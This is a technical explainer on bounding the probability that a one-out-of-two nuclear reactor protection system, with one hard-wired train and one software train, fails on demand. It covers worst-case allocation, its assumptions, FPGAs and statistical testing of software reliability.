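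By contrast, assuming that hardware and software in the X-train never fail on the same demand hardly changes the worst case in this example. If they failed independently of each other within each class, it would be 7.317 in a million instead of 7.322.

### Comparison with the better train alone

An assessor without information about demand classes can claim only the pfd of the better train. This limit is the smaller of PY and PXh + PXs, where PXh is the average pfd of the X-train's hardware. In the example, PY is 466 in a million and PXh + PXs is 1,136 in a million, so the limit is 466 in a million. Worst-case allocation lowers this limit by a factor of 64.

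The factor comes from the limit on how often the two trains can fail together. For the pair to fail as often as the Y-train, every Y-train failure would have to coincide with an X-train failure. Most of the Y-train's failures, 360 of the 466, happen on class 6 demands, when a valve or relay happens to be broken. The X-train's program would have to fail on exactly those demands and work on others of the same class. But the program receives no information about the state of the Y-train's valves, so its failures cannot track the Y-train's breakdowns. Independence within each class expresses this mathematically. At worst, the program fails on every demand in a class, and in this example the Y-train still succeeds on at least 99.1% of them.

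The advantage therefore depends on the Y-train's pfd being far below 1 in every class. Bishop and colleagues point out that the advantage can disappear in contrived cases, usually with implausible numbers. Suppose the Y-train fails on every demand in a class that makes up one demand in 2,000, and never fails otherwise. Its average pfd is 0.0005, similar to the Y-train's in the example. A program with an average pfd of 0.001 could fail on every demand in that class, and the pair would then be no more reliable than the Y-train alone. A rare event that is certain to disable the Y-train, such as an earthquake far beyond its design limits, has this effect on a smaller scale.

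### A quick version of the bound

A rougher bound needs no sorting or filling. Every pY(i) in the software term is at most equal to the largest of them, so the term as a whole cannot exceed PXs times that largest value:

system pfd ≤ H + PXs × (largest pY).

For the example, this is 0.214 + 9 = 9.21 in a million, against 7.32 from the full procedure. In the 2004 paper, the product of PXs and the largest pY is the exact maximum of the software term when the Y-train's weakest class is common enough to account for the software's entire average pfd. The four-class example meets this condition because the two classes with a Y-train pfd of 0.009 together make up 1% of demands, so its quick and full bounds are both 28.8 in a million. When the weakest class is too rare, the quick bound still holds but is higher than necessary.

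Its software part does not depend on how common each class is. That is useful when the Y-train's worst classes are rare events whose frequency is itself a rough estimate. (The hardware term still depends on these shares.)

Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, give a bound of the same form for two programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If no demand causes more than a given proportion of the possible programs to fail, the average pfd of a pair is at most that proportion times the average pfd of a single program. They apply the bound to about 3,000 programs that people wrote for a simple mathematical problem. The hardest input caused about 23% of these programs to fail, so adding a second program would cut the average pfd by a factor of at least 4.4, whatever the demand profile. Like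 Eckhardt and Lee's result, this bound concerns the average over possible pairs, whereas worst-case allocation gives a bound for the pair in the plant.

### Other values for the software's pfd

Bishop and colleagues calculate their six-class example only for a software pfd of 0.001. The same procedure with other software pfds gives the following system pfds, in failures per million demands.

| Software's average pfd | Worst-case bound | Same software pfd in every class | Ratio of these two | Quick bound | Smaller of the two trains' pfds |
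|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 46.8 | 2.3 | 900 | 466 |
| 0.01 | 61.2 | 4.87 | 12.5 | 90.2 | 466 |
| 0.001 | 7.32 | 0.68 | 10.8 | 9.21 | 466 |
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.26 | 3.9 | 1.11 | 236 |
| 0.00001 | 0.304 | 0.218 | 1.4 | 0.304 | 146 |

Each time the software becomes ten times more reliable, the bound falls by less than a factor of ten. The step from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by a factor of only 1.7, the next two steps by factors of 8.4 and 7.2, and the last by a factor of 3.4.

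The gain at the top of the table is small because the Y-train's pfd drops sharply between class 4 and class 5, from 0.006 to 0.0005. Classes 1 to 4 make up 1% of demands, so a program with a pfd of 0.01 can fail on practically all of them. Those failures account for nearly all of the bound of 61.2 in a million. A program with a pfd of 0.1 fails ten times as often, but the additional failures must be on class 5 demands, where the Y-train misses only one in 2,000, so they add only 45 in a million to the bound.

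The hardware term stays at 0.214 in a million however good the software is, so its share of the bound grows towards the bottom of the table and is 70% at a software pfd of 0.00001. Class 4 contributes 0.162 of this 0.214 because both sets of hardware have a fairly high pfd for that class and it makes up nearly 1% of demands. To lower the bound past this point, an engineer has to improve the hardware.

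Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, explains why the gains are less than tenfold even in the middle of the table. It is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) includes the standard result that the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases equals the highest average loss obtainable by reweighting all the cases, as long as the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/τ.

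The software's failures weight the classes of demands in the same way. If a program has an average pfd of 0.001, its pfd in any class is at most 1, which is 1,000 times the average, so no class can have a weight above 1,000. Apart from the small correction for the X-train's hardware, the software term in the bound is therefore PXs multiplied by the Y-train's average pfd over the fraction PXs of demands on which the Y-train is most likely to fail.

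That average rises as the software improves. The Y-train's pfd averages 0.0011 over the worst tenth of demands, 0.0061 over the worst hundredth, 0.0071 over the worst thousandth, 0.0081 over the worst ten-thousandth and 0.0090 over the worst hundred-thousandth. A better program fails less often, but in the worst case a larger proportion of its remaining failures occur on the demands where the Y-train is weakest.

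The quick bound uses 0.009 throughout. It is almost exact at the bottom of the table but useless at the top, where it gives 900 in a million, which is worse than the figure for the Y-train alone.

The quick bound also limits the error from using the same software pfd in every class. The worst case is at most the figure obtained that way multiplied by the ratio of the Y-train's largest pfd to its average pfd. In the six-class example this ratio is 0.009 / 0.000466, or about 19. In the four-class example it is only 1.8, and the actual difference is smaller still, 28.8 in a million against 24.8, because the hardware term makes up most of both figures. An assessor can calculate the ratio without any information about the software. If it is close to 1, the variation in the software's pfd between classes hardly matters.

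### Changing the hardware figures

With a software pfd of 0.001, class 3 contributes 86% of the bound in the six-class example. If extra equipment halves the Y-train's pfd in class 3, from 0.007 to 0.0035, the bound falls only from 7.32 to 6.42 in a million. Class 4, at 0.006, then comes before class 3 in the order and can take all the software pfd that class 3 held. Halving the Y-train's pfd in class 4 as well lowers the bound to 4.09 in a million. In general, improving one class helps only until another takes its place, so an engineer has to recalculate the whole allocation after each proposed change.

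The same recalculation shows that using fewer classes raises the bound. If an analyst merges classes 1 to 3 and uses their highest hardware pfds (0.009 for the Y-train and 0.006 for the X-train), the bound rises by about a quarter, from 7.32 to 9.24 in a million. Most of the increase comes from applying class 1's Y-train pfd to class 3, which is nine times as common as classes 1 and 2 together. Merging only classes 1 and 2 raises the bound by barely 1%, because both are rare and their Y-train pfds are nearly the same.

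## The assumptions behind the bound

The calculation is exact, so the bound can be wrong only if an assumption or input is wrong. Bishop and colleagues assume that a failure in one train cannot cause a failure in the other. They also assume that the Y-train has the same pfd for every demand in a class, which in practice means that it has no design faults. They need a complete list of demand classes with their frequencies, and an average pfd for the software. Some errors in these premises only make the bound higher than necessary, but others make it too low, so the pair could fail more often than the bound allows.

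### Isolation between the trains

Bishop and colleagues argue that the trains fail independently on any given demand because they are isolated from each other. Even a small imperfection in the isolation would make the bound optimistic. In the worst case of the six-class example, the X-train fails on 1,136 demands in a million. If one in 100 of these failures also disabled the Y-train, that alone would cause about 11 joint failures per million demands, which is more than the bound of 7.32.

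Isolation has to cover the services each train depends on, as well as its cabinets and cables. ONR counts any service whose loss could stop a safety system working, such as power or cooling, as part of that system. It counts maintenance, testing and calibration as services too.

Shared components are the simplest problem to correct. Suppose both trains have to close the same valve, which jams once in 10,000 demands. The pair then fails at least 100 times per million demands, however reliable the other components are. An analyst who enters the valve in each train's fault tree, as if there were two valves, will miss this. The remedy is to take the valve out of both trains, calculate the bound for what remains, and add the valve's pfd.

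Shared sensors and the processing of their signals need the same treatment. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. A poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in data on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, caused the accident. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

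Maintenance can weaken both trains even if they are not physically linked. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list maintenance, procedures, installation and location among the "coupling factors", the conditions that allow one cause to disable several components. For example, a technician might calibrate the sensors of both trains against the same faulty reference instrument.

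An analyst can treat such a state as another demand class, like a severe earthquake. Suppose that one demand in 1,000 arrives while both trains are miscalibrated, and that the Y-train and the X-train's hardware then each have a pfd of 0.1. Adding this class to the six-class example raises the bound from 7.32 to about 101 in a million, so an analyst who overlooked it could understate the bound by a factor of nearly 14. ONR points out that testing redundant equipment at staggered times, instead of all at once, reveals common-cause failures sooner, so periods of miscalibration would be shorter.

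A fault that affects only the Y-train usually needs no separate class. The program receives no information about the fault, so the analyst can include it in pY(i). Routine servicing can be an exception. If staff always service the Y-train while the plant is at low power, it will be out of action more often when demands begin at low power. The program may also be less reliable at low power, so these demands need a separate class.

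An analyst who cannot list the shared causes might use a beta factor instead. Bao and colleagues use a scoring table, originally by R. A. Humphreys, that rates eight defences against common-cause failure. The worst scores give a beta factor of 0.3 and the best give 0.001. With the Y-train's pfd of 466 in a million, these factors give about 140 and 0.5 joint failures per million demands. Two very different trains should score well, but the range is too wide for a beta factor to replace a list of specific causes.

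### A constant pfd within each class

Bishop and colleagues consider a constant pfd reasonable because the pfd of hardware depends much more on which equipment a demand requires than on the state of the reactor. Only the Y-train needs a constant pfd. If the pfd of the X-train's hardware varies within a class, its average over that class is sufficient.

Suppose the Y-train's pfd varies between classes of demand. One class makes up 1% of all demands, and the Y-train fails on 0.5% of the demands in it. No other class has a higher Y-train pfd. The software's average pfd is 0.00005, which is less than the class's 1% share of demands, so all of the software's failures could fall in this class. The software term of the bound is therefore 0.00005 × 0.005, or 0.25 in a million.

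That figure is right if, say, a valve jams at random in one case out of 200. But suppose the Y-train always works on 99.5% of the class and always fails on the other 0.5%, perhaps because a trip limit is wrong for very slow leaks. Those demands make up 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 of all demands, which equals the software's average pfd. If the software fails on these demands and no others, both trains fail on 50 demands in a million, 200 times the software term.

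The average pfds and the expected number of Y-train failures are the same in both cases. The difference would appear only if someone repeated one of the slow leaks. A Y-train with a random fault would nearly always work the next time, whereas one with the wrong limit would fail every time.

The factor of 200 is 1 divided by 0.005, so the possible error is larger when the Y-train is more reliable. If the Y-train's pfd could vary without limit in every class of the six-class example, an assessor could claim only the pfd of the better train, 466 in a million. But if the variation is moderate, so that no demand has a Y-train pfd more than twice the figure for its class, the true software term is at most twice the calculated one.

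In their 2004 paper, Bishop and colleagues warned that their results would be "too optimistic" if the pfd varied within a class, and added that calculations for two hardware trains have the same weakness. They were not very worried, because the hardware's pfd probably varies little within a class and analysts usually choose cautious figures. The bound is certain to hold if the figure for each class is at least as high as the true pfd of every demand in it. Merging classes at the highest pfd among them, as the 2014 paper allows, follows the same rule.

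In the slow-leak example, the highest true pfd is 1. Using it for the whole class gives a software term of 50 in a million, which is correct but no lower than the software's pfd alone. If the software's average pfd were 0.001, the same choice would give 1,000 in a million. An analyst who knew about the slow leaks could get a tighter bound by putting them in a separate class, which would limit their contribution to 50 in a million.

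The rule requires a maximum over all demands in the class, but a fault tree gives the probability that the necessary equipment is broken. That probability is the same for every demand that needs the equipment, so the fault tree cannot reveal a trip limit that is wrong for only some of those demands.

### Design faults in the Y-train

A wrong trip limit is a design fault. Design faults are the main reason to doubt that the Y-train's pfd is constant, and they make the bound optimistic. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend a more conservative method, intended for two software-based trains, when the Y-train has complex logic that assessors do not trust to be free of design faults, even if that logic is hard-wired.

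The case for trusting the Y-train therefore depends on its simplicity. According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), another guide for inspectors, the justification for Sizewell B relied on the claim that its secondary protection system was simple and hardware-based. Littlewood and Rushby think this system could perhaps have been claimed to have no design faults, though they expect that a regulator would accept high confidence in this but not certainty.

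ONR's guide to safety systems gives two reasons for having more confidence in simple hard-wired equipment. Engineers know more about how long it lasts, and they can more easily show that its periodic tests are comprehensive, so a failure should not persist beyond the next test. Engineers cannot rely on periodic tests of a complex system to find design faults.

A hard-wired system can still be complex. ONR suggests that an inherently complex task is probably simpler to do in software, because engineers have well-established methods for developing complex programs but lack equivalent methods for complex circuits. It adds that very few protection functions in nuclear plants need to be complex. A hard-wired train is a good candidate for the Y-train if it compares one temperature with one limit, but not if it combines many signals and applies different rules in different operating states.

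Even a very simple circuit can correctly implement a wrong specification. ONR calls the requirements specification a common and easily overlooked source of error, and Littlewood and Rushby include misunderstood requirements among the faults that two channels can share. If the engineers who analysed slow leaks misjudged how the plant would behave, they may have given both trains unsuitable limits for the same demands. Using temperature in one train and pressure in the other makes this less likely, but both limits may still come from the same analysis of the accident.

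For this reason, the coincidence in the slow-leak example is more plausible than it looks. An exact match between the two sets of failures is contrived, but a partial match is enough to matter. If only a tenth of the software's failures fell on the slow leaks, both trains would fail on 5 demands in a million, which is still 20 times the software term.

### Programmable chips

Some protection systems use programmable logic chips, the best known of which is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA contains many simple logic elements that an engineer can connect in different ways. The engineer describes the required behaviour in a hardware description language, and design tools turn the description into a pattern of connections. VTT, a Finnish research centre, says that this work has much in common with software development, although the product is a hardware component with no operating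 system.

The chip can contain design faults, which is what matters for the bound. ONR tells inspectors to treat systems that use such chips the same way as software-based systems. Nuclear regulators take the same view in a common position on safety-critical software, available from ONR, which describes a programmable logic device as "not just hardware".

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers it a common misunderstanding that FPGAs are less complex than microprocessors and therefore safer. Its 2010 *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* calls them "fundamentally complex software designs implemented by hardware engineers". The design tools can also introduce faults. In some projects, they "optimised" a design by removing redundancy engineers had included deliberately. Checking the result is difficult because the file that configures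 the chip depends on information that manufacturers do not normally release.

Complete testing would settle the matter, but NRC reports that it is usually infeasible even for a fairly simple FPGA design. A circuit that votes on four yes-or-no signals has only 16 possible inputs, so a technician can try them all. A chip that reads four 12-bit sensor values has 2⁴⁸ possible inputs, or about 280 trillion. At a million tests a second, trying each one once would take about nine years. If the chip's response also depends on earlier readings, as it does when it calculates a rate of change, far more tests are needed.

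A train built on an FPGA should count as a second software train unless its logic is small enough to test completely. The bound requires a reliable pfd for the Y-train in every class, and technological diversity between the trains does not provide one. There are still good reasons to use an FPGA in one train. Energiforsk (2015), a report on FPGAs for the Nordic nuclear industry, lists their diversity from microprocessors as an advantage. The two trains then need not share an operating system or a compiler, which removes some causes of joint failure.

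The regulators' common position warns that instruments, electrical devices and other components may also contain such chips without the knowledge of the people responsible for the plant's safety. In a report for the NRC, Poore, Nack and colleagues call such a component an "embedded digital device", whether it contains software or programmable logic. A Y-train with hard-wired logic may therefore not be hardware-only if it has modern pressure transmitters. If the X-train uses the same model of transmitter, one design fault can disable the sensors of both trains. An assessor has to check every component, including the power supplies, before treating a train as hardware-only.

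### Complete classes and their frequencies

The method also needs a list of all demand classes and the share of demands in each. Bishop and colleagues could take theirs from the reactor's existing safety case. ONR expects every plant to have a "fault schedule", which lists all postulated faults with unacceptable consequences, how often each occurs, and which systems protect against it.

Errors in the shares of listed classes often have little effect on the bound. If class 1 in the six-class example were ten times as common as the analyst thought, the bound would rise only from 7.32 to 7.51 in a million. If class 3 were twice as common, the bound would hardly change. In both cases, the software's failures only move between classes with similar Y-train pfds. An analyst who overstates the share of the weakest classes makes the bound slightly higher than necessary.

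Omitting a class is more serious. The "salami slicing" that ONR warns against leads to the same error, because a thousand classes that each contain one demand in a million together contain one in a thousand.

Some demands are missing because nobody foresaw them, including the designers of both trains, so both trains might fail. The procedure can allow for this with an extra class in which every pfd is 1. If one demand in 100,000 belongs to this class, the bound for the six-class example rises from 7.3 to 17.3 in a million.

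The share of unforeseen demands is harder to choose. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000 would require a record of about 300,000 demands, all matching entries in the list. An unforeseen type of event with exactly that frequency would still have a 5% chance of never appearing in so many demands (0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Protection systems act rarely, so no plant has such a record. A bound of a few in a million therefore includes a judgement that almost no demands are missing from the list.

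### Needless shutdowns

The system pfd covers only failures to act when a demand occurs, not needless shutdowns. A one-out-of-two system may have more needless shutdowns than a single train, because either train can shut down the plant on its own. If each train causes one needless shutdown every ten years, the pair causes about one every five years.

These shutdowns cost money and can also reduce safety. ONR notes that they force staff to restart the plant more often, which can be a more dangerous mode of operation. The shutdowns also put pressure on operators to resume work before fully dealing with the fault, and make operators less likely to believe a genuine alarm. Whether a failure is safe depends on the hazard. ONR gives the example of a seat belt whose buckle tends to jam shut when it fails, which protects a passenger in a collision but not in a fire afterwards.

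Needless actions can also create new demands. ONR treats spurious failures of computer-based systems as possible initiating events, which may start a sequence leading to a release of radiation. If the X-train's program causes such an event, for instance by opening a valve at the wrong time, the train may be unable to respond to it. ONR advises giving no credit to a safety system that is not independent of the fault it is meant to protect against. The calculation therefore needs a separate class for events caused by the X-train, in which the X-train's pfd is 1 and only the Y-train provides protection.

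### The software's average pfd

The remaining assumption is that the assessor knows the software's average pfd. Bishop and colleagues take an estimate of it as given and do not examine how uncertain that estimate is.

If the assessor overestimates how often the software fails, the bound is only higher than necessary, but an underestimate makes it too low, by at most the same factor as the error in the estimate. This limit holds because any additional software failures fall on classes where the Y-train is at least as reliable as in the classes already filled. In the six-class example, the bound rises by a factor of 8.4 if the program fails ten times as often as the assessor believes (0.01 instead of 0.001).

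The average must also come from the same demand profile as the shares of the classes. In the worst case for that example, the program never fails in classes 5 and 6, which make up 99% of demands. Tests from only these two classes would therefore find no failures, however many were run.

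## Where the software's failure probability comes from

An assessor can estimate the software's average pfd by statistical testing, which means running the program on many simulated demands and counting its failures. A program good enough to protect a reactor will usually pass every test, so the assessor has to calculate an upper limit on the pfd from a run of successes.

### Counting failure-free tests

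Suppose that the program's true pfd is q and that an engineer picks test demands at random from the demand profile in operation. The program passes one test with probability 1 − q and N tests in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. If N is so large that this probability is below 0.01, a program with a pfd of q or worse would very rarely get through. Statisticians then say that N failure-free tests show, with 99% confidence, that the pfd is below q. The required number is the smallest N for which

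(1 − q)^N ≤ 0.01, or N ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − q).

For small q this is about 4.6 / q. Other confidence levels only change the 0.01.

| Pfd to demonstrate | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

A pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many tests, but going from 99% to 99.9% confidence takes only half as many again.

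The software-based system at Sizewell B was originally required to have at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because the hard-wired system could support a stronger claim. The statistical tests came after the reactor was licensed. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands, according to *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020). This was slightly more than the 4,603 in the table, whereas the original requirement would have needed about 46,000.

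### A realistic profile and a reliable judge

The formula is valid only under certain conditions, which Bishop and Povyakalo take from the standard IEC 61508. Demands must be as frequent in the tests as in operation, the outcome of one test must not affect another, and some mechanism must detect every failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, all of them successful.

Tests of a protection system are fairly easy to make independent. Operators normally reset the system after each trip, so the program starts every demand in the same state, and engineers can run tests in quick succession. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers still have to check that nothing builds up over time in the software or the test equipment. Small departures from independence can matter a good deal, according to *Conservative Software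 Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

Building the profile and judging success take more work. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes a campaign of 10,000 tests on a digital system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system controls the cooling of an experimental loop and trips the reactor if conditions there become abnormal. To get a realistic profile, the researchers used the plant's existing risk assessment to identify the 200 combinations of component failures most likely to cause a demand. They sampled these in proportion to their frequency and varied the details, such as how many seconds a valve took to close. A simulation of the loop then produced the pressures, temperatures and flows to feed into the system.

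Three of the 200 combinations account for 86% of the demands, so most of the tests were variations on a few events. This is appropriate for a profile meant to match operation, but the campaign gave little information about rare events.

Every simulated event should end in a trip, but the trip can come too early or too late. In the first run, Chu and colleagues counted 964 early trips and 27 late ones. They recalibrated the equipment, removed some artificial noise from the signals and ran all 10,000 tests again, which left 16 early trips and 45 late ones. They attributed the remaining mistimed trips to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert the signals, and counted no failures. The first run had also included one apparent failure to trip, which they attributed to the test set-up because it did not recur in 100 repeats.

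Such decisions affect the result. Chu and colleagues assumed that, before the tests, every pfd between 0 and 1 was equally likely (a "uniform prior"). Under this assumption, the mean pfd after n tests with r failures is (r + 1) / (n + 2). For 10,000 tests without a failure, the mean is about 0.0001, and a single genuine failure among them would have doubled it.

### From a confidence level to a single probability

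The bound uses the probability that the program will fail on the next random demand. An assessor who is unsure of the pfd gets this by averaging the possible pfds, weighted by how likely each one is. A confidence statement does not determine this average, because it does not limit how high the pfd could be if the claim is wrong.

The 99% in the test formula means that a program that misses the pfd target would have at most a 1% chance of passing. To conclude that this program has a 99% probability of meeting the target, the assessor also needs a prior distribution for the pfd. A uniform prior gives almost the same count, 4,602 tests instead of 4,603, which is why both numbers appear in the literature.

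In their 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues work out how high the mean can be. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is at most 0.001 and can say nothing else about it. The mean is highest if the pfd is exactly 0.001 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.

Nearly all of this failure probability comes from the 1% of doubt. In the six-class example, a software pfd of 0.01099 raises the worst-case bound from 7.3 in a million to about 62 in a million.

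The same arithmetic applies to an argument that Bishop and colleagues noticed in the Sizewell B discussions. People were reasonably confident that the pfd was below 1 in 10,000, so they proposed to claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. This is justified only if "reasonably confident" means at least 99.91%.

### Why it is safe to insert the mean

Inserting a mean into this bound does not understate the effect of the bad cases. Worst-case allocation fills the classes in descending order of Y-train pfd, so each equal addition to the software's average pfd raises the bound by no more than the one before. In the six-class example, the increase per unit of software pfd falls from 0.009 in class 1 to 0.0004 in class 6.

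A curve that flattens in this way is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the bound at the mean software pfd is therefore at least as high as the average of the bounds over all the pfd values the assessor considers possible.

It can be much higher. In the example above, the software's pfd is 0.001 with probability 0.99, for which the bound is 7.32 in a million. With probability 0.01 the program always fails, leaving only the Y-train, which fails 466 times in a million. The average is

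0.99 × 7.32 + 0.01 × 466 = 11.9 in a million,

against 62 from inserting the mean. An assessor who keeps the two cases separate can therefore claim a figure about five times lower on the same evidence.

The doubt contributes 4.7 of the 11.9 in a million. With 99.9% confidence in the same pfd, its contribution falls to about 0.5 and the total to 7.8 in a million. If the assessor treats the confidence level as a probability, this improvement requires about 2,300 extra tests.

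All of this assumes that the hardware figures are fixed. If they are uncertain for the same reason as the software's pfd, inserting means can give too low a result. Suppose that both trains rely on one accident analysis, which is equally likely to be good or poor. If it is good, the software's pfd is 0.0005 and the Y-train's highest pfd is 0.005. If it is poor, both are three times as high. The means are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10 in a million. The products in the two cases are 2.5 and 22.5 in a million, which average 12.5 in a million. The difference is again due to covariance, here between the assessor's uncertainties instead of between demands.

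### Conservative Bayesian inference

A pfd of 1 makes no sense for a program that has passed even one test. The calculation above allows it because it uses only the assessor's summary, not the test results behind it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the test results directly. The assessor states a few beliefs held before testing, such as "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.0005". Many prior distributions fit such a statement. The method updates each of them with the test results, using Bayes' theorem, and takes the most pessimistic answer.

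Bishop and colleagues calculate this example. Before any tests, the worst prior again places the doubtful 1% at a pfd of 1, and the mean is 0.010495. After 50 failure-free tests, the mean is at most 0.000573, and the worst prior places the doubtful 1% at a pfd of about 0.02. A program with that pfd would still pass all 50 tests more than a third of the time. One with a much higher pfd would almost certainly have failed, and one with a much lower pfd would add less to the mean.

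Because the bound is concave, the assessor can insert this figure directly. In the six-class example the bound falls from 61.4 to 4.3 in a million, so 50 tests remove most of the effect of the doubt. This works only because the assessor was already 99% sure of a pfd below 0.0005, and someone has to justify that belief from how the program was built and checked.

Further tests achieve little because the worst prior places the other 99% at exactly 0.0005, which keeps the mean at or above that value and the bound at or above 3.8 in a million. To reduce the bound further, the assessor must say how likely smaller pfds are. One option is to give a probability that the program has no faults, which a long run of successes then increases. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met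 a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of fault those objectives address.

A uniform prior avoids such questions, but Salako and Muhammad show that it is less conservative than its even chance of a pfd above 0.5 suggests. The first few successes rule out the very high pfds, and after that the result depends on how the prior spreads its probability over the very low ones.

They kept only three probabilities from the uniform prior: that the pfd is below one in a million, that it is between one in a million and a second value, and that it is above the second value. They then looked for the worst prior that agrees with all three. The aim was about 99% confidence that the program would handle its next 46 demands. With the full uniform prior, this takes 4,602 failure-free tests. With the worst priors, it takes between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the second value.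 By this measure, most of the confidence that 4,602 tests appear to give comes from the smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which nobody has any evidence.

The choice of method matters even more when the software fails during testing. The usual practice is to correct the fault and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the correction made no difference. Under this rule and a uniform prior, one failure raises the total requirement from 4,602 to 9,229 demands. Restarting always takes fewer demands, even if the failure came on the last test (4,602 + 4,602 = 9,204). With the worst priors, the total after one failure is between about 52,000 and 63,000 demands.

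### Tests of separate components

Sometimes engineers cannot test the whole computer system at once. At both Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, they could obtain the hardware of only one component for statistical testing. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore derive a limit for the system from failure-free tests of its components:

pfd ≤ ln(1/α) / Nmin,

where 1 − α is the confidence level. To find Nmin, the analyst lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of component failures that make the system fail, and adds up the tests of the components in each. Nmin is the lowest of these totals.

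The formula does not assume that components fail independently. In the worst case, the components of one cut set all fail on the same demands and no other component fails. Every test of a component in that cut set, and no other test, is then a chance to discover the problem. Bishop and Povyakalo find this worst case with the same filling procedure as in worst-case allocation.

For example, engineers might have 3,000 tests to divide among three components, two of which must work. If the components run different programs and each gets 1,000 tests, any two have 2,000 between them, and the upper limit on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 0.0015. If two components get only 100 tests each and the third gets 2,800, the least-tested pair has 200 tests and the limit is 0.015. If all three run the same program, they can only fail together, so all 3,000 tests count and the limit is 0.001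 however the engineers divide them. Likewise, if the four channels of a train run the same program, engineers can do all the tests on one channel.

Diverse programs give a higher limit than identical ones because the tests have to rule out more possibilities. Different programs could fail in pairs in ways that identical copies cannot. The higher limit does not mean that diversity makes the system worse.

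The best division of tests is harder to see for less regular systems. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find it. In the paper's example, a system of five components fails if component 5 fails, or if components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1, 3 and 4 fail together. The best use of 20,000 tests is 8,000 on component 5, 4,000 each on components 1, 2 and 3, and none on component 4. Every cut set then has 8,000 tests, which gives a limit of 0.00058 at 99% confidence. Dividing the tests equally among components 1, 2 and 5, which are enough to keep the system working, would leave some cut sets with only 6,667 tests and give a limit of 0.00069.

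These limits are still confidence statements, so an assessor has to convert them to a mean like any other.

### Evidence for each class of demand

Random tests from the operational profile are an inefficient way to rule out the pattern of failures that the bound assumes. In the six-class example, the program fails on practically every demand in classes 1 to 3, which together make up one demand in 1,000. A series of 4,603 random tests includes only four or five such demands on average. About one series in 100 includes none, and a program with this failure pattern would pass only those series.

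Testing each class separately is far more effective, because the demands are simulated and a laboratory can run as many examples of a once-in-a-century event as of a common one. If 459 random demands from one class produce no failure, the software's pfd in that class is below 0.01 with 99% confidence.

Suppose that the software's pfd is at most 0.01 in every class and its average is still 0.001. The worst-case allocation proceeds as before, but with this limit it assigns 0.01 to each of classes 1 to 5. Those classes contain a tenth of all demands, so they account for the whole average (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The products of f(i) and pY(i) for those classes add up to 106 in a million. The software term is a hundredth of that, 1.06 in a million, and the hardware term adds 0.21 in a million. The bound therefore falls from 7.32 to 1.27 in a million.

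| What the assessor knows about the software | Failure-free tests, at 99% confidence per claim | Bound, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| Average pfd at most 0.001 | 4,603 from the operational profile | 7.32 |
| Pfd at most 0.01 in every class | 459 in each of six classes, 2,754 in total | 4.87 |
| Average at most 0.001, and at most 0.01 in classes 1 to 4 | 4,603 from the profile and 459 in each of four classes, 6,439 in total | 1.27 |

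The second row has a lower bound than the first and needs fewer tests, although its claim about the average is ten times weaker (0.01 instead of 0.001). The third row shows that limits for classes 5 and 6 are unnecessary once the average is known, because what remains of the average after subtracting the contributions of classes 1 to 4 can raise the pfd in class 5 only to 0.01.

Bishop and colleagues themselves say that estimates for each class are far better than a single average. Chu and colleagues also aim for such estimates, and their method produces a separate failure probability for each accident sequence in a plant's risk assessment.

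The bounds in the table are calculated as if each claim were certain. If an assessor has 99% confidence in each of six claims, confidence that all six are true could be as low as 94%. Raising that to 99% takes 637 tests per class, or 3,822 in total, which is still fewer than 4,603. If nothing limits the software's pfd when a claim is wrong, 1% doubt can add as much as 4.7 in a million, several times the 1.27 in the last row. Reducing that contribution to 0.1 in a million takes about 99.98% confidence, which requires nearly twice as many tests per claim as 99% confidence does.

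A realistic profile is also harder to establish within a rare class. Engineers testing the response to a broken coolant pipe need to know how often each size and position of break occurs, but a plant may never have had such a break. Even for ordinary component failures, Chu and colleagues often had to assume that every value in a range was equally likely, for example that a valve might take anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds to close.

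## A machine-learning component in the software train

Engineers build a machine-learning component by fitting a mathematical model, such as a neural network, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In the X-train, such a component could use sensor readings to determine whether the plant needs to shut down.

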